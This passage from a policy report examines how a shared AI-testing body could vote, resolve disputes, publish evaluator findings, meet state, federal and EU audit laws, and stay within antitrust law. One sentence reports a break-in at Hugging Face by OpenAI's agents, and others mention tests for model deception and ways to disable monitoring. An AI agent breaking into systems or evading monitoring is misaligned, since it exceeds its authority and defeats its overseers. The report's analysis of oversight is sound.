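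In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik adapted the Shapley value to measure this kind of influence. The members again join one at a time in every possible order, and a member's influence is the share of orders in which its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one.

| Developer | Share of the bill | Influence, simple majority | Influence, at least two thirds | Influence, at least three quarters |
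|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| B | 33% | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| C | 22% | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| D | 11% | 0% | 17% | 8% |

D would do best under the two-thirds rule, which gives it more influence than its share of the bill. Raising the threshold further mostly helps the two largest members in this case, although it may seem to protect the small ones.

When the members choose a cost-sharing rule, they also choose how votes are distributed, perhaps without noticing. If they divide the bill by revenue, A pays $45 million and has 45 of the 90 votes. The other three together have exactly half, which isn't a majority, so A has a veto even under the simple majority rule. If the body excuses D from paying, D also loses its votes.

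Giving each member one vote avoids this. With four members, all three thresholds require three votes, and each member has a quarter of the influence. But if six start-ups join and pay nothing, they will hold six of the ten votes and could order a $100 million cyber range at the expense of A, B, C and D.

A double majority would deal with both problems. A budget might need the support of more than half of the members, and those supporters might have to pay at least two thirds of the money. A and B could not pass a budget alone because they have only two of the ten votes, and the six start-ups could not because they pay none of the money. Some budgets would fail, so last year's budget should continue until the members agree on a new one. Otherwise a member that wanted less testing could get it by blocking every proposal.

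### Who sits on the board

Members can vote on a budget once a year, but a board has to make decisions between those votes. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from mid-sized firms and three from large firms. A small brokerage therefore helps choose governors regardless of how much it pays in fees. An AI testing body could similarly reserve seats for smaller developers like Cohere.

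On a board with seven public and six industry members, the industry needs to persuade only one public member to win a vote. That makes the "composition drift" at FINRA a practical problem, since one public member who hopes for a job at an AI company could be enough. The body could require safety decisions to have the support of a majority of the public members as well as of the whole board, so that the industry would have to persuade four public members instead of one.

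Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. They expect foreign governments to hesitate to rely on certificates from an American body funded by American companies. But these governments wouldn't be neutral on every question. France, for instance, has an interest in how the rules affect Mistral.

Existing AI industry bodies offer few voting or appeal rules to copy. The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised a charter and an executive board when they announced it in 2023, but the Forum doesn't appear to have published how it counts members' votes or how a member can appeal. SAFA's founders have published no voting rules, and press reports cover the candidates for its chair but not who would choose the rest of the board.

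### Consensus without unanimity

Decisions about test methods need expertise more than money, and American standards bodies have long experience of making such decisions among competitors. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on using private standards, defines consensus as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The process must also be fair, open to interested parties and balanced between them, and include a way to appeal.

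The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits standards developers, has more detailed rules in its *Essential Requirements*. They define consensus as substantial agreement among the people and organisations that a standard directly affects. This requires more than a simple majority, and the committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it. For a safety standard, ANSI usually considers a committee balanced if no category of interest holds more than a third of the seats. On a committee of twelve, AI developers could hold at most four. The other eight seats might go to evaluators, business customers, and a mixture of academics and public-interest groups.

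Suppose this committee proposes a new deception test, and D objects that the test mistakes short reasoning for concealed reasoning. D's models reason briefly because that is cheaper. Under rules like ANSI's, the dispute would go through these steps:

1. D sends the committee its objection and any evidence, such as ten harmless answers that the test marked as deceptive.
2. The committee tries to resolve the objection, perhaps by changing how the test scores short answers, and replies in writing with its reasons.
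3. If D isn't satisfied, all voting members receive the objection and the reply, and can change their votes.
4. The committee takes its decision. In an example that ANSI gives, most members must return a ballot, and two thirds of those voting for or against must approve. If ten of the twelve return ballots and one of them abstains, six votes are enough.
5. The committee tells D that it can appeal.

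D could win an appeal by showing that the committee never considered its ten examples. Still thinking the test was bad wouldn't be enough, because ANSI's appeals cover whether a committee followed its procedure, not whether the standard is technically right. D would have to take the test while its appeal was pending.

This procedure suits a body that worries about looking like a cartel, because it leaves a written record of how the committee treated its smallest member. But standards often take more than a year to agree, and Hassabis wants to revise the tests perhaps every quarter. The committee could approve the topics, the scoring and the passing score, then let the body's specialists replace individual questions without another ballot.

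MLCommons handles objections to individual results more quickly. Companies that submit results to its main benchmark, MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, can inspect each other's code before publication. A company that suspects a violation must object by a deadline, give its name, and point to the lines of code and the rule they break. A review committee then settles the objection. The system works because competitors have the skill to find each other's mistakes and a strong reason to look for them.

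A safety body couldn't copy all of MLPerf's rules. Competitors would learn a great deal from inspecting an unreleased model, and they could use objections to delay its release. MLPerf also lets a company withdraw a result before publication. That is harmless when the result is a computer's speed, but a developer that could withdraw a bad result from a biology test would have no reason to take the test. The requirement to cite specific evidence by a deadline is still worth keeping for objections from the developer whose model is under review.

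### Second opinions on a finding

Kalkar and colleagues would give the developer a set period to respond to an evaluator's finding about its model. The developer can fix the problem, dispute the finding with reasons, or both. If it makes a fix, the evaluator retests the model and checks that the fix hasn't caused new problems. If it disputes the finding on technical grounds, the case goes to a "skilled IVO panel" of one or more licensed evaluators that took no part in the original work.

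The fund administrator would choose the panel and pay it from the protected reserve. The developer could choose neither the first evaluator nor the panel, but it could object to an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest. Any disagreement that remained after the panel's review would stay visible in the record.

An evaluator could also report that it didn't have enough evidence, so a developer couldn't treat missing evidence as a pass. If B refused to hand over its monitoring logs, the evaluator would report that nobody could assess the monitoring, and a regulator or customer could draw its own conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues regard findings as evidence for others to act on, so neither the evaluator nor the panel would decide whether a model may go on sale.

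The proposal has a statistical weakness, because only a developer with a bad result has a reason to ask for a second opinion. Suppose an evaluator detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If every flagged developer asks for a second opinion, and the panel is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently, the share of safe models wrongly flagged falls from 10% to 1%. This would protect developers but leave the public less protected, because the share of dangerous models that remain flagged would also fall, from 80% to 64%.

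A panel would probably do better than this if it examined the first evaluator's evidence instead of starting again. The body could also send a random share of good results to a panel, like the random checks in Gujarat, and pay for these reviews from the protected reserve.

A second opinion also takes time. If a panel needs two weeks and the model would have earned an extra $5 million a day, a wrongful flag costs the developer up to $70 million. Allowing release during the review would be cheaper but would defeat the purpose of testing before release. The body could instead appoint the panel when it assigns the evaluator, so that the panel would already know the test plan and could start on the day of the dispute.

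### Binding arbitration

Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes that aren't about science to an arbitration authority whose decisions would be final and legally binding. For example, an evaluator might ask for a model's training records while the developer insists that they are irrelevant or too sensitive.

The evaluator would first record what it wants and why. The developer could then propose an alternative, such as a summary or supervised access on its own premises. If they couldn't agree, the authority would decide whether to accept the alternative or make the developer comply. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets a large online platform propose other data when researchers ask for something it considers too sensitive. Kalkar and colleagues don't say who would appoint the authority or how long it would have to decide.

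The Bangladesh Accord was a voluntary arrangement with binding arbitration. Clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed it. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. A complaint went first to this committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award.

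In 2016 the unions brought two cases against two global brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers repair dangerous factories on time and failing to make the repairs affordable for those suppliers. The brands, whose names remain confidential, argued that the cases were inadmissible because the unions hadn't met the Accord's conditions for arbitration. The tribunal rejected that argument in September 2017.

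Both brands settled within months, so the tribunal never ruled on whether either had broken the agreement. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 was for a union fund that supports workers. The terms of the other settlement are largely confidential. The current International Accord still provides for binding arbitration, but no later case appears to have become public.

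Breaking a voluntary promise can evidently become expensive once it is written into an enforceable contract, but the White House accord gives nobody the right to bring a comparable case.

The unions' role is harder to reproduce. They represented the people who would die if a building collapsed, and they could take a brand to arbitration without anyone's permission. If only AI developers sign SAFA's contracts, only competitors and SAFA itself could bring complaints. Competitors may prefer not to bring cases against each other, because any of them could be the next defendant. A public-interest organisation with the right to bring cases would come closer to the unions' role.

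The pace is also a problem. About a year and a half passed between the first filing and the second settlement, and a leading AI developer would release about nine models in that time. An AI body would need to appoint arbitrators in advance who could rule on access within days. They could decide any claim for money later.

### The fight over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October.

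The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second idea would protect secrets but shrink an already tiny pool of qualified people.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want approval rights over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. How much evaluators can publish then depends heavily on what counts as confidential, since information about how a company trains or monitors a model can be both a trade secret and the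 best evidence of a risk.

The evaluators had already published their terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They asked for full editorial control and freedom to report their disagreements with each other or with company staff, and said evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings. More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October.

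On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR staff access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted content.

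Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

The lowest level is the most worrying. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. An evaluator hoping for promotion has the same reason to be lenient as one hoping for another contract, though this may not influence SecureBio at all. Automatic promotion after, say, two reviews without a leak would remove most of that pressure.

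METR's next reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November under an older arrangement separate from the one announced in October, showed how much a company can withhold even without a veto. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

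In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The redactions limited how precisely METR could describe that acceleration.

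Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, but it is also convenient, because almost anything worth hiding from a competitor would help that competitor go faster.

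Anthropic hasn't always redacted so heavily. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. In its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and the company's stated reasons for them. METR had read the unredacted version, so it could tell readers whether the missing passages mattered, but readers can rely on that assessment only if they trust METR. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that such trust isn't enough, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is secret. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are still immature, so other researchers need the evidence to find out which methods work.

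OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The blogger thezvi quotes extracts containing these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

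Transluce has weaker rights and can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know what an employee there can see. thezvi agrees and notes that the evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal messaging system and can talk only to certain people.

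Evaluators may also soften a report even when no formal restriction applies. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters, they also said that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A duty to give access, like the one Nguyen and colleagues propose, would protect evaluators from this pressure better than a right to publish does.

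### Delayed publication and minority reports

Delaying publication works well for secrets that lose their value over time. If an evaluator finds a way to disable a model's monitoring, publishing it before the developer has fixed the problem would help attackers, but publishing it three months later would help other developers check their own systems. Some training secrets also become less valuable as competitors catch up. The evaluator should never publish instructions for making a pathogen, because they stay dangerous.

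Whether evidence is published by default matters more than the length of the delay. For instance, the body could publish redacted evidence automatically after six months unless the developer persuaded an arbitrator to extend the period. To get an extension, the developer would have to explain why each passage was still sensitive. Without a fixed date, the evaluator would have to keep asking for permission to publish, probably while trying to arrange its next review.

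At the current pace, a six-month delay still spans three model generations. Delayed evidence can improve the science and show whether an evaluator's judgment was sound, but it comes too late for a customer deciding whether to use the model. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose publishing a short statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limitations, and giving the oversight body the full report, including the confidential parts. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar division into public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Under either system, someone other than the developer and its evaluator could check the evidence behind a redaction.

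Minority reports help when experts disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two members of a three-person panel conclude that A's model can't reliably help a novice make a pathogen, and the third thinks the test gave the model too little time. The majority's finding would stand, so the disagreement wouldn't delay A, but customers and regulators would learn about the third member's doubt. The next committee to revise the test would also know to examine the time limit.

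A developer could abuse minority reports by finding an expert to dissent from every bad result. To prevent that, the body could accept these reports only from its assigned evaluators who have seen the full evidence. It could also require those evaluators to name the test or assumption they dispute. The developer's objections would go in a separate reply.

A minority report is much less useful if the developer can redact the evidence behind it. Similarly, METR has the right to question Anthropic's redactions in public, but readers can't tell who is right without seeing the removed passage. An arbitrator who had read the passage could settle the dispute, and if METR won, the passage would go back in.

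## What laws and bills say about who pays and who is covered

A statute can bind developers that never joined a testing body and so aren't subject to its votes or arbitration. In an October 2026 survey of American legislation, Kalkar and colleagues list only one enacted law that requires outside audits of frontier developers, in Illinois. California and Connecticut have voluntary schemes, the European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code, and several bills are before Congress. Neither Illinois, California nor the EU has created a pooled fund for evaluators.

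Most of these measures identify a frontier model partly by the number of calculations used to train it. The American threshold is usually 10²⁶, and the European one is 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who pays the evaluator? | Who falls below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer | Companies with no model above 10²⁶, or with annual revenue up to $500 million |
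| California SB 813 | Enacted, criteria due by 2028 | No | The assessed company may pay | Nobody has to take part |
| EU AI Act and code | In force, but the code is voluntary | For signatories of the code's safety chapter, with exceptions | No rule, so normally the developer | Models below 10²⁵, unless the Commission designates them |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Yearly audit, plus IVO reports every six months for the largest | The developer for the audit, no rule for the IVO | Companies with no model above 10²⁶, or with low revenue or low AI spending |

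### What is compulsory

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's main safety rules. California's and New York's frontier-safety laws do not require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

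This audit checks whether the developer has followed its framework, the procedures it must publish for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor also examines the developer's internal controls, but doesn't test the models. The framework must explain how the developer uses outsiders to assess risks, and with each new model the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But the Act sets no minimum for outside testing, so a developer could promise very little, keep that promise and pass its audit. At the current pace, it could also release six models between audits.

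The Illinois Act doesn't specify how deep the audit should go. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how far the auditor relies on the company's own statements. They recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. Illinois could have written such levels into the law, and without them a developer can probably buy a cheap audit if it wants one.

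California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, deals with evaluators rather than developers. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire an IVO. But if someone sues a developer over harm its model caused, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

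Connecticut offers a similar benefit. Its HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards it sets. According to Kalkar and colleagues, taking part is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result to support their defence in civil cases. A $1 million evaluation would be worth buying for this reason alone if it cut the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by more than two percentage points. That may persuade a company that sells to hospitals or banks, but it is a weaker reason to test for disasters, which a company may expect never to reach a court.

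The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the code of practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models.

The July version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have imposed two duties. Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Department of Commerce, which would report at least every six months on whether the company was reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The IVO would review both the models the company released and those it used only internally. A developer wouldn't need the IVO's approval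 before a release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Which developers fall below the line

Illinois counts a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Meta and Google therefore count as large regardless of how much they earn from AI, and a rich company can't avoid this classification by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

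The July FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending on AI development, both measured over the previous three years. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the two tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and IVO assessment |

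A company has to meet both conditions to enter a tier. A developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, $400 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would not need an audit in Illinois, but would need one under the July bill. Its model would also be well above the European threshold, so if the company had signed the code's safety chapter, it would normally need outside evaluators for each new model.

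A start-up that had raised and spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the audits in both Illinois and the July bill, however capable its model was. Such a company seems possible, since Safe Superintelligence reached a high valuation without a product. Spending alone would have been a better test than spending and revenue together. The revenue condition protects companies that can't afford an audit, and a company that spends $4 billion a year doesn't need that protection because it can easily afford one.

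The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, audits would be a heavy burden only for the smallest developers. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its revenue, and a company with $50 million in revenue 2%. Illinois could have covered the smaller company too and paid part of its audit bill.

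The EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply regardless of a developer's revenue, so a small company with a covered model has the same basic duties as Google. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can add equally capable models trained with less computation.

### Who pays

In Illinois, the developer hires and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The July FRONTIER Act copies both conditions for its annual audit. California likewise lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates" and on terms that don't depend on the findings. These conditions prevent developers from paying a bonus for a pass, but they don't remove the larger conflict of interest in having developers pay their own auditors.

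The FRONTIER Act has no clause on who pays the IVO. The developer presumably would, since it must "retain" one, and a very large developer would then pay both the auditor and the IVO. The Commerce Department could also demand extra assessments at any time, for instance to check whether another evaluator reached the same findings. The Act doesn't specify who would pay for these.

The same bill would license only IVOs that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. An organisation whose income came entirely from four or five AI companies would find that hard to show. The department would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, which would determine how strict the independence requirement was. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

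Another clause could lower the price of an assessment by reducing the insurance that licensed IVOs need. It would make them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. They would also have less to lose from careless work, so deterring it would depend mostly on the department's power to revoke licences.

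#### The Illinois fee

Illinois has the closest thing to a compulsory cost-sharing rule for frontier developers. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The fee is the developer's "pro rata share" of what the state's emergency management agency estimates it will cost to administer the Act that year.

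The Act doesn't define that phrase. If administration cost $2 million and A, B, C and D were the only large developers, equal shares would be $500,000 each. Shares by revenue, using the earlier percentages, would be $1 million, $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000. The amounts are small, but the agency will have to choose a formula, and its choice could become a precedent for dividing larger costs.

Developers must also make up any deficit from earlier years. Read literally, this requires a company that first qualifies in 2029 to help pay for a shortfall from 2028, when it wasn't covered. The agency could avoid that by charging each deficit to the companies that were on its list at the time. Because the rule protects the agency from a bad estimate, the agency needs a smaller reserve than a voluntary body would.

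The fee pays for officials who run the reporting system and review incident reports, not for evaluators. The July FRONTIER Act's fee would be narrower, covering only the cost of registering large developers. Licensing and supervising the IVOs would cost much more, but the bill neither charges anyone for that work nor appropriates money for it. California's law contains no fee or appropriation, so the agency has to find the money elsewhere in its budget.

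The EU code doesn't specify who pays for tests before release. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model for research on its risks. A nonprofit evaluator therefore doesn't pay to run the model, but it still pays its staff.

### Who can be excused

A covered developer in Illinois can meet federal requirements instead of the state's if the agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. A developer that chooses this route and fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois Act. This sensibly avoids paying for two audits of the same thing. A certificate from SAFA wouldn't qualify, because the substitute has to be federal. SB 315 has no hardship waiver and no exemption for a developer that thinks its own tests are good enough.

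The July FRONTIER Act has no individual waiver either. The department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but couldn't lower them. If more efficient training meant that a dangerous model needed only a tenth of today's computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The EU code is more flexible and lets a signatory do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when a model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been fully assessed. The developer must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and that nothing else about it, such as its design or the tools it can use, is likely to increase the risk. This resembles TSCA's exemption for an equivalent chemical. The EU exemption should spare developers many repeat tests of minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison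 itself and saves money and time if it finds the new model at least as safe.

In the second case, a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This could realistically happen because so few evaluators are available, but a developer could also abuse the exception by offering too little money or too short a deadline and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. A pooled fund with evaluators on long assignments would make that excuse much harder to use.

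Smaller companies that have signed the code aren't exempt from external evaluation. They can ask the Commission's AI Office for help, which may include support or resources for finding and using evaluators. If the office paid, this would work much like the public subsidy for D discussed earlier. But the office doesn't have to help, so a small company can't count on the money when it plans a release.

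Under the Act itself, any developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer remains covered unless the Commission agrees.

### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no law on outside testing of frontier models by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released in June. They split most of it into 11 bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became a separate bill in July, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

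The June draft would also have authorised $100 million a year in public money for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The annual amount is ten times CAISI's recent budget and slightly more than the whole $90 million programme of A, B, C and D. An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

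*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals as currently the leading ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
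- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from July, when the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own audits. Its sponsors named the Illinois law as a target in their summary. Under the July clause, a company with high revenue but less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years could have become exempt from the Illinois audit without being subject to a federal one.

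The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, and AP reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Senator Mark Warner has introduced another bill that would set up a framework for pre-deployment testing, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

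The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would move much of the work from private evaluators to officials, whose salaries would need funding. Placing five government evaluators in each of six companies at METR's salaries would cost $6 million to $10.2 million a year, which is most or all of CAISI's recent annual budget. Under an approval system, a staff shortage would delay every release. A developer that loses $5 million for each day of delay might willingly pay a fee that shortened the wait. Drug companies accepted user fees in 1992 largely because the Food and Drug Administration promised faster reviews in return.

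### What compulsion changes

A company that refuses a test gives up a certificate under a voluntary arrangement but commits a breach under a law, where the deterrent depends on the penalty. A large developer that skipped its first Illinois audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million, roughly what a thorough audit costs, so a company that cared only about money might risk the fine in the first year. The maximum rises to $3 million for each later violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

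The July FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that went without an IVO for a month could owe up to $30 million. Under the EU Act, the Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model for evaluation. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million.

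None of this requires developers to share the cost of testing. Each of the six signatories of the White House accord could hire its own auditor, comply with the Illinois Act and never contribute to a common question bank or cyber range. The Act prevents developers from free riding on a competitor's audit, because each must have its own, but it doesn't stop them from free riding on common resources that others pay for.

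Developers could still save money by voluntarily sharing audit work. Suppose an audit costs one company $1 million, including $400,000 for methods that would work equally well for A, B, C and D. Four separate audits would cost $4 million. If all four companies used the same auditor and it developed the methods once, the total would be $2.8 million, or $700,000 each. California's law encourages a related saving by directing the state to accept, where practicable, reports that a company has already prepared for similar requirements.

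Illinois's rules on auditor independence could limit how a jointly funded body supplies these audits. The developer must retain the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. If SAFA employed the auditors and was funded by its members' contributions, a court might decide that it had a financial interest in those members. SAFA could instead collect the money and pay separate audit firms, with each developer signing the contract for its own audit. The Act doesn't address this arrangement, so the developers would want the attorney general's opinion first.

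What a legal duty requires matters as much as how binding it is. In the cost-sharing example, D had little reason to pay $10 million towards the basic suite when it could buy a $500,000 audit instead. The Illinois Act requires D to buy the audit if its revenue is high enough, but gives it no more reason to pay for the suite. An approval system that accepted only the full suite would give D that reason. D would have to pay $40 million alone or $10 million with the others, so it would probably join even without a clause requiring it to share the cost.

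## What competition law allows

Unless a law requires developers to pool their testing, they can do so only by agreement, and agreements between rivals attract scrutiny under competition law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of this scrutiny may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones. They may also have wanted to protect trade secrets, but legal uncertainty alone can deter a cautious company.

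The main provision of American competition law, known as antitrust law, is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, a court normally won't ask whether they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

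Both kinds of case require an agreement, so a developer that delays a model on its own initiative doesn't violate Section 1, even if its competitors then decide separately to do the same.

### How sharing a bill can go wrong

Paying jointly for a cyber range is unlikely to harm anyone, but the members could go on to coordinate what they sell, which would be a danger. If A, B, C and D agreed to add the same safety surcharge to their subscriptions, they would be fixing prices, even if they spent the money well.

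AI developers could also fix prices as buyers. The six signatories of the White House accord would take a serious legal risk if they agreed on a maximum price that each would pay its own auditor. A pooled fund that buys evaluations itself has a better defence, because the joint buying is part of a real joint project. But a fund that employed most of the world's few hundred evaluators could still harm competition by forcing down their pay.

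Another risk is that B could learn when A plans to launch from a shared queue for the classified tests. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two appeal courts in recent American cases about pricing software asked whether the software pooled competitors' private information. A shared evaluator also holds several competitors' secrets, so it should keep the queue confidential and pass on only what the members need for safety.

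The cost-sharing rule can also leak information. If two members, A and B, split a known bill in proportion to revenue, each can calculate the other's revenue from its own share. With four members, A learns only the total for the other three. Fixed fee bands like FINRA's avoid this if an independent accountant collects the revenue figures.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. A successful private plaintiff normally receives three times its loss. Each company in an unlawful agreement can be liable for the whole amount, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that a company held liable can't make the others contribute. If a start-up proved that an unlawful exclusion had cost it $20 million, D could owe $60 million, although it pays only $10 million of the testing budget under the Shapley value. The members could agree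 in advance to divide any damages in the same proportions as the fees.

### What the 1993 Act protects

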